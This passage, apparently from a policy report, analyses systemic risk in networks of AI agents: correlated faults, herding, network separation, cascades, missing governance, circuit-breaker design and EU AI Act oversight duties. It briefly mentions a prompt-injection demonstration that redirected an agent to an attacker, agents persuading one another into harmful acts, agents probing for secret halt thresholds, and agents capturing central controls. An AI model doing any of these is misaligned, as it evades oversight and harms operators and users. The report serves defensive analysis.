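compared with an average of 0.18 over all 100 days. In a simulation of up to 2,048 agents, the result levelled off at 0.752. Without the shared fault, it would be about 0.18 for 100 agents and 0.153 for 10,000, so in that case adding agents does help.

Using several models reduces the danger if their faults are independent. The next table extends the example by dividing the agents equally among models, each with an independent 3% chance of a fault.

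| Number of models | Average harm | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Adding a second model helps only a little because it again almost doubles the chance that at least one model has a fault. Real models may also share training data or software, which would make their faults less independent than the table assumes.

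Nagaraj and Lee also prove that monitoring can't reduce this shared risk when the harm is irreversible. They assume that monitoring detects an action only after it has happened. They acknowledge that, for a single agent, the result weakens if a reviewer can sometimes block the action first. This is a good argument for compulsory delays, because an alarm raised during the delay can still prevent the harm.

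### How much separation helps

Agents can also create a common risk by copying one another, even if each runs on a different model. To show this, Nagaraj and Lee remove the shared fault and let each agent respond to the others:

*L*ₖ = λ × (average harm caused by the other agents) + *ξ*ₖ.

The number λ measures how strongly an agent follows the others. In a large network, average harm settles at μ/(1 − λ). With μ = 0.15, average harm is 0.167 when λ is 0.1 and 0.375 when λ is 0.6.

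Suppose agents follow one another weakly in normal times (λ = 0.1) but strongly under stress (λ = 0.6), and stress occurs 3% of the time. Average harm is then 0.173 overall but 0.292 in the worst 5% of periods (the expected shortfall). This excess risk of 0.119 doesn't disappear as the network grows.

One remedy is to divide the agents into *m* equal groups and let each agent respond only to others in its group. If the groups come under stress at different times, a bad period in one will often coincide with a normal period in another. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the excess risk approaches zero as *m* increases, but they calculate that it does so slowly.

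| Number of groups | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.023 |
| 64 | 0.011 |

Going from 16 groups to 64 only halves the excess. When the number of groups, *m*, is large, the excess falls in proportion to 1/√*m*, because the random variation in an average of *m* independent quantities shrinks at that rate. Cutting the excess to a tenth would take 100 times as many groups.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the groups experience stress independently. A financial crisis or a major cloud outage could affect them all at once, and separation would then remove none of the excess. The model also assumes that agents follow one another more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models copied others less than human finance professionals did, although models instructed to maximise profit copied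 more when copying was profitable. That experiment did not test the effect of stress. All the numbers are illustrative, not measurements of real agents.

Separation works much better against a fault that spreads from agent to agent. Let β be the average number of others that each affected agent would infect in a large network. If β is below 1, outbreaks stay small. If it is above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a fraction *S* of the network, where

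*S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*).

With β = 2, this is about 80%. Splitting the network into 16 sealed groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place to 5%, so here the limit is proportional to 1/*m*. An attacker can exceed this limit by starting outbreaks in several groups at once.

The groups have to be separated along every route by which harm can spread. In another of the paper's examples, shared passwords and tools give β = 0.8, which is safe on its own. But agents can also persuade one another to do something harmful, which adds 0.4, and the total of 1.2 lets an outbreak reach 31% of the network. A company that perfectly isolated its agents' accounts and machines could still be at risk if it let them all exchange messages.

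### Gaps that no existing actor fills

In an open environment, no marketplace stands between the agents, so most of these controls have nobody to run them. Reid and colleagues identify several jobs that no existing organisation is in a position to do:

- **Issuing identities.** The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. There is also no reliable way to tell everyone that an identity is no longer valid.
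- **Keeping reputations honest.** A rating system has to resist fake reviewers. It also has to correct for language models' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism. No system in use does both.
- **Watching the whole population.** A marketplace can count its members' transactions, but nobody has a similar view of agents across the internet.
- **Stopping a cascade that crosses platforms.** Each operator can halt only its own service. No one has brought the operators together to agree on when to halt, how to undo changes, or who decides.

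The last gap is partly legal. Suppose a public directory of software tools starts spreading a harmful update to agents at dozens of companies. Its operator could shut the directory down, but this would also interrupt unaffected companies, which might sue. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have. An operator worried about lawsuits has a reason to wait for certainty, which slows the response.

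Companies and researchers have begun building some of the missing infrastructure. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets shops and banks see that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf. Project NANDA at MIT is building a shared directory with reputation scores for agents. Neither provides a way to halt agents across platforms.

### Objections and replies

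Businesses use agents partly because they are fast, so slowing them down makes them less useful. If agents hand a task over 20 times and each handover waits ten minutes, the delays add up to three hours and 20 minutes. The best solution is to delay only the final commitment, such as the payment, and let agents exchange drafts and offers without waiting. A ten-minute delay hardly matters in a purchase that takes days to negotiate, but it would be a serious problem in balancing an electricity grid, which needs other protection.

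Strict rules may also drive agents to markets with looser ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks add cost and delay, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. They suggest certificates that allow safer agents to charge more, insurance as a condition of entry, and international standards that leave agents nowhere to escape the rules. These could work where a regulated market offers something its rivals can't, such as customers or insured payments. They would do little about agents that only swap information or free software.

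Agents can also leave a market without their owners choosing to. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source program, accept messages from an attacker through Telegram. Restricting each agent to a list of approved connections defends against this better than any rule about which markets to use.

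Whoever can halt a market has power over everyone in it. A marketplace operator that also sells its own goods could pause its competitors and claim it did so for safety. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the central controls. They recommend several independent overseers but don't explain in detail how to keep them accountable. One option would be to let the operator slow trading on its own authority but require an outside body to confirm any pause longer than, say, an hour.

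Both proposals would keep the exact thresholds for a halt secret so that agents can't stay just below them. Secrecy could also avoid the rush to sell that some researchers have found before stock-market halts with published thresholds. But it makes abuse harder to detect, because a seller that doesn't know the thresholds can't easily show that the marketplace violated them. An independent auditor could keep a copy of the thresholds and check every halt against them. The marketplace would also have to change them regularly, because an agent can find a fixed threshold by increasing its activity until it triggers a halt.

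False halts are hard to avoid in a system that checks constantly. A monitor that checks once a minute and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will give one about every week. Graded responses reduce the harm from false alarms, since a brief slowdown does much less damage than a full stop. Requiring a second, independent signal before a full stop would make false halts rarer, but it would also delay the response to a real fault.

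Tomašev and colleagues call for a safe way to resume work after an unjustified halt. Restarting everything at once could cause a new overload, as the cloud outages showed, so the market should reopen in steps. Some services can't stop safely, so the researchers would exempt essential activity from a general pause. Someone would then have to decide in advance what is essential, and agents would have a reason to claim that their own work qualifies.

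### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out a duty of human oversight for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
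- interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, and EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

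Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with human oversight of individual high-risk systems. It sets no maximum response time and doesn't require anyone to be able to stop a group of agents with different owners. An agent that buys servers would probably not count as high-risk, so the article wouldn't cover it. Article 15 is more relevant because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, but this duty applies to each system separately rather than to the network.

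Existing laws cover how programs interact in particular fields. The EU's MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, requires exchanges to make their members test trading algorithms. Exchanges must also be able to slow orders and halt trading. Competition law prohibits agreements to fix prices, whether or not companies use software to carry them out, but it is much harder to apply when programs keep prices high without any agreement. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software that several competitors use as part of an illegal agreement, or whose recommendations one company coerces another into following.

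No general law in force in the EU or the United States appears to make anyone responsible for how different owners' AI agents affect one another. If agents from ten companies together caused a cascade, each company might have met its own oversight duties, and none would have had a duty to monitor the network as a whole.
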